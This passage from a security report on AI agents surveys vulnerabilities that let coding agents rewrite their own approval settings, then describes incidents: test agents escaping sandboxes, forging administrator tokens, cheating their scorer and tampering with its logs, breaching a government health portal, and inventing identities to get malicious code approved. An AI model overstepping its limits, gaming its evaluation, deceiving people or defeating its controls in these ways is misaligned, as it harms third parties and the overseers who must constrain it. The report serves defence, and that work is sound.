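For the shop, the fixed rules would still handle the order's price and the $200 limit, and the model would judge only whether the customer's account qualifies for a refund. Even if customers fooled the model every time, the daily ceiling would still limit unapproved refunds to $200,000.

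The shop would also have to limit repeated attempts. A rule refuses the same $400 request every time, but a customer can tell a model a different story after each refusal. If each attempt at an improper refund had an independent 17% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three attempts would be 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. Claude Code returns control to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The shop would need to count refusals per order, because a customer can start a new conversation.

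Limits on a message's fields can't prevent some harms. An email that promises a customer free repairs for life can satisfy every rule about its recipient and length. The shop has to accept the model's error rate on messages like that or have an employee read them before they go out.

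## Vulnerabilities, incidents and practice in deployed systems

Coding agents take many of their fixed limits from settings files, which list the commands that may run without approval or the external programs the agent may start. These files are often in the project folder where the agent works. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found that several widely used products had vulnerabilities that let an agent change the settings governing its own approvals. The vendors fixed the vulnerabilities and published advisories confirming them.

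### Agents that could change their own permissions

GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, could write to a project settings file that controlled whether it had to ask before acting. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the discoverer's account, explains that planted text could lead the agent to switch off its approval requests and take over the programmer's machine. The discoverer had described the same pattern in another coding agent, Amp, a few days earlier, and considered it common enough to look for in every security review. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reports that Microsoft rated the fault "important", recorded no exploitation and considered future exploitation less likely.

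Cursor, a code editor built around AI, required approval before its agent edited a sensitive settings file but not before it created one, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail*. If a project didn't have the file yet, a misled agent could create one that named a program for the editor to run. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* describes a later Cursor fault in which the check on protected files treated capital and small letters as different. Many computers treat them as the same in file names, so the check could fail to recognize a file it was supposed to protect.

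Claude Code's fault also involved a missing file. Its sandbox made one settings file read-only, but a second file had no protection if it didn't exist when the program started, according to OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create that file and add commands that would run outside the sandbox after a restart. Genevois Informatique's *Claude Code Has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* (2026) gives the severity score. CVELogic's *Claude Code has Sandbox Escape via Persistent Configuration Injection in settings.json* reproduces Anthropic's notice that most users received the fix automatically.

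| Product and fault | Class of fault | Severity, out of 10 | Repair | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, CVE-2025-53773 | Command injection, through settings the agent could write | 7.8 | Microsoft's fix, August 2025 | STAR Labs |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | Approval for editing a sensitive file but not for creating one | 8.6 | Version 1.3.9 | SecurityWeek |
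| Cursor, CVE-2025-59944 | Mishandling of capital letters in file names | 7.3 | Version 1.7 | Geordie AI |
| Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725 | Trust boundary violation, through a settings file missing at start-up | 7.7 | Version 2.1.2 | Genevois Informatique |

The scores combine how much harm an attack could do with how easy it would be to carry out. They don't measure how often attacks happen, and small differences between them mean little because they come from more than one version of the scoring system.

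In all four cases the agent could write to the policy that governed it, which Biba's rule against writing upward forbids. Cursor and Claude Code protected their settings, but only particular files under particular conditions, and each time somebody found a condition the designers had missed. Claude Code's sandbox also broke Biba's rule about folders, because it locked a file but left the folder above it writable.

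A patch that adds one more file name or condition closes only the reported gap. Vulners' *CVE-2025-61593 Cursor CLI Agent* describes another case, in which planted text could get Cursor's command-line agent to change its protected settings. It is safer to keep every setting that grants permissions somewhere the agent's tools can't write.

Moving the settings doesn't help if an approval isn't tied to what the user approved. Check Point Research found that once a user had accepted an outside tool's configuration, Cursor kept trusting it even after someone replaced the command inside. In a shared project, anyone with permission to edit the file could make that change. BeyondMachines rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 and reports that version 1.3 fixes it. Tying each approval to a hash of the exact configuration, as the L3M runtime does for build scripts, would have cancelled the approval as soon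 as the command changed.

An agent may also be able to alter the enforcement point. Rapid7 reports that before version 3.0, a Cursor agent could get write access outside its workspace and overwrite the helper program that confined its commands, so that later commands ran unconfined. Rapid7 also describes a related fault in which Cursor failed open. When it couldn't work out where a file path led, it wrote to the file without asking instead of refusing.

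### The July intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Many of the agents looked for the test's answers instead, and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of its live systems.

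No decision component judged the agents' actions. OpenAI had removed its usual safeguards to test the models' full abilities, and it confirmed in its incident report that Codex's Auto-review wasn't in use. The main barrier was that the agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, an internal service that fetched the packages for them.

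On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet. The agent then reached it by exploiting flaws in Artifactory. Artifactory was part of the trusted computing base, because a failure in it could defeat the ban on internet access.

The agents also tampered with Artifactory itself, in ways that match several of the weaknesses a decision component can have:

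- **An unchecked signature.** In June, Artifactory accepted a forged administrator token with an invalid signature and issued a valid one in return.
- **Two readings of one request.** Artifactory interpreted a single request in two different ways, and so stored a program supplied by an agent under a trusted program's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the substitute.
- **A stolen key.** On 19 July, agents using a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in readable storage, and made themselves new administrator tokens.

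Agents that had gained control of OpenAI's cloud cluster could change network boundaries as well as get around them. They created new connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. OpenAI is now adding controls meant to stop workloads, or services they have compromised, from changing their own network boundaries. It also advises other organizations to assume that models may attack the systems that control them.

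People had chances to intervene. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory and took it offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. An "ask a person" verdict has the same weakness, since it protects the shop only if the employee understands what the refund request means.

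The agents did attack one component that returned verdicts, the program that scored their answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside account by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Greenblatt (2026) says the agents found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the cheating, partly by tampering with logs. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors finally received. A decision component judges proposed actions rather than finished work, but the episode shows that agents can attack the program judging them without being told to.

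A decision component might have stopped the intrusion. OpenAI later ran Auto-review on records of some of the agents' work, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This result is encouraging but preliminary, and a replay can't show how the agents would have responded to a refusal. When a route was blocked, these agents looked for another, so a live reviewer would soon have faced different actions, perhaps better disguised. A reviewer running on the cluster that the agents took over would also have needed protection from them.

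OpenAI wrote most of the public record. The outside investigators spent six days on its premises, and METR took no payment. According to METR's statement of scope, reprinted in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, the investigators did not examine the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. The account of what happened on 19 July therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's own statements.

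### The Australian portal and other incidents

In June 2026 another OpenAI agent got into the website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from a different agency, the agent retrieved both public and non-public files from the Medicare website.

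Two sets of controls might have stopped the breach, one of them at OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent ran without the safeguards typical of public models. It is unclear from the published accounts whether anything checked the agent's web requests before they left OpenAI, so the decision component may have been absent or have allowed them.

More is known about the portal because documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November give details of OpenAI's notification email. In it, OpenAI's security team wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through its public reporting page, without an account or password. The model read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. This suggests that the model got past the portal's access checks without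 altering them, although the email doesn't identify the exact flaw. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

A third incident began in May, when OpenAI agents took over pages of DSEWiki, a German-language programming wiki, and used them as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents' environment was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents kept posting even after the wiki's administrator began deleting their pages. The published account doesn't make clear whether the fault was in the rule or in whatever enforced it.

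In another case, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's human maintainer to approve it. The institute noticed unusual data leaving the test system and contained the incident within an hour.

None of these accounts describes an agent corrupting a working component that was judging its actions. The closest claim is in Help Net Security's *Jozu Agent Guard targets AI agents that evade controls*, which relays an unverified report from the security company Jozu that an agent in Jozu's own tests shut down the process enforcing its policy and erased the logs. Jozu made the report while launching a product meant to prevent this.

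### Failures that nobody counts or notices

Neither advisories nor incident reports show how often these failures occur. An advisory establishes that a fault existed, but not how many people ran the affected version or how many agents used the fault. Cursor's longer list of advisories might mean that it was less safe than its competitors, or only that more researchers examined it. Researchers could learn more by surveying companies about where their decision component runs and which accounts can write to its policy. Asking whether they have "guardrails" would reveal much less, because all the products in the table had some.

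Many failures probably never become public. The Australian agency didn't detect the intrusion into its portal. OpenAI found it almost two months later, while reviewing what it described as billions of test and training runs. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public, and nobody there saw the email until the next day. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Australia's prime minister has said the investigation will also examine why government systems didn't detect the breach.

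OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) writes that unnamed employees had known about it for weeks and described pressure from executives to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone to do so.

The number of hidden failures depends on what share of failures becomes public, which nobody knows. The three OpenAI incidents imply three or four failures in total if nine in ten become public, and about 30 if only one in ten does. Ordinary companies are also less likely than OpenAI to search old records for misbehaviour, and if a corrupted decision component falsified its own log, there might be nothing for them to find.

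The known incidents also occurred under unusual conditions. OpenAI was running internal tests with safeguards reduced or removed, and some of the models were unreleased. Its reports therefore provide much more evidence about what capable agents do when little restricts them than about how often they would defeat a well-protected decision component.

### What official guidance asks for

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes the 30-page document as the first cybersecurity guidance from these five countries specifically on AI agents. NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand agency, lists risks from an agent's components and connections as well as from its behaviour. The law firm A&O Shearman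 says the guidance recommends building in security controls from the outset and starting with low-risk tasks. For example, the shop could let its agent answer questions about delivery dates for a few months before letting it issue refunds.

In July, the Australian agency issued further advice (ASD, 2026), which asks organizations to set explicit limits on what agents may plan and do on their own, log their actions and the outcomes, and have a way to halt the agents. All three measures depend on denying agents access to the controls.

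The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, lists the ten main risks in applications built on language models. Its 2025 list recommends that the system receiving a request enforce authorization, instead of relying on a language model to decide whether an action is allowed. Under this advice, code would apply the shop's $200 limit. Read strictly, it also advises against using a separate model to decide, as Claude Code does with its classifier, at least when nothing else limits what that model can approve.

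However, moving the decision outside the model isn't enough to protect it. Copilot's approval setting was in an ordinary file outside the model, and the agent could still change it.

Control AC-25 in NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for information systems, explicitly requires protecting the decision component. It calls for a reference monitor that meets the three requirements Anderson's panel set in 1972. But NIST doesn't include AC-25 in its standard selections of controls for low-, moderate- or high-impact systems, so an organization can follow even the strictest selection without adopting it.

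NIST is also working on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorization, a question that its 2020 paper on zero trust, Special Publication 800-207, left open. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) lists NIST's standards initiative for AI agents among the developments likely to bring stricter compliance demands. Identity mattered at OpenAI, where many research workloads shared an Artifactory credential that agents used to exchange messages and, later, to gain administrator rights. Separate credentials would have made it easier to see which agent was doing what and to cut it off, but they would not have fixed the flaw that let Artifactory accept a forged token.

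An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine suggests a practical test for organizations that already use agents. They choose one important action that an agent took last week and try to explain it from existing records, including which agent acted, what it was allowed to do and why the action was permitted.

The shop could do this with a single $140 refund. It should also find out which people and programs could have changed the policy, the decision component or the log on the day of the refund. If its agent can run commands, the most direct check is to try changing a copy of each from the agent's account on a test machine.
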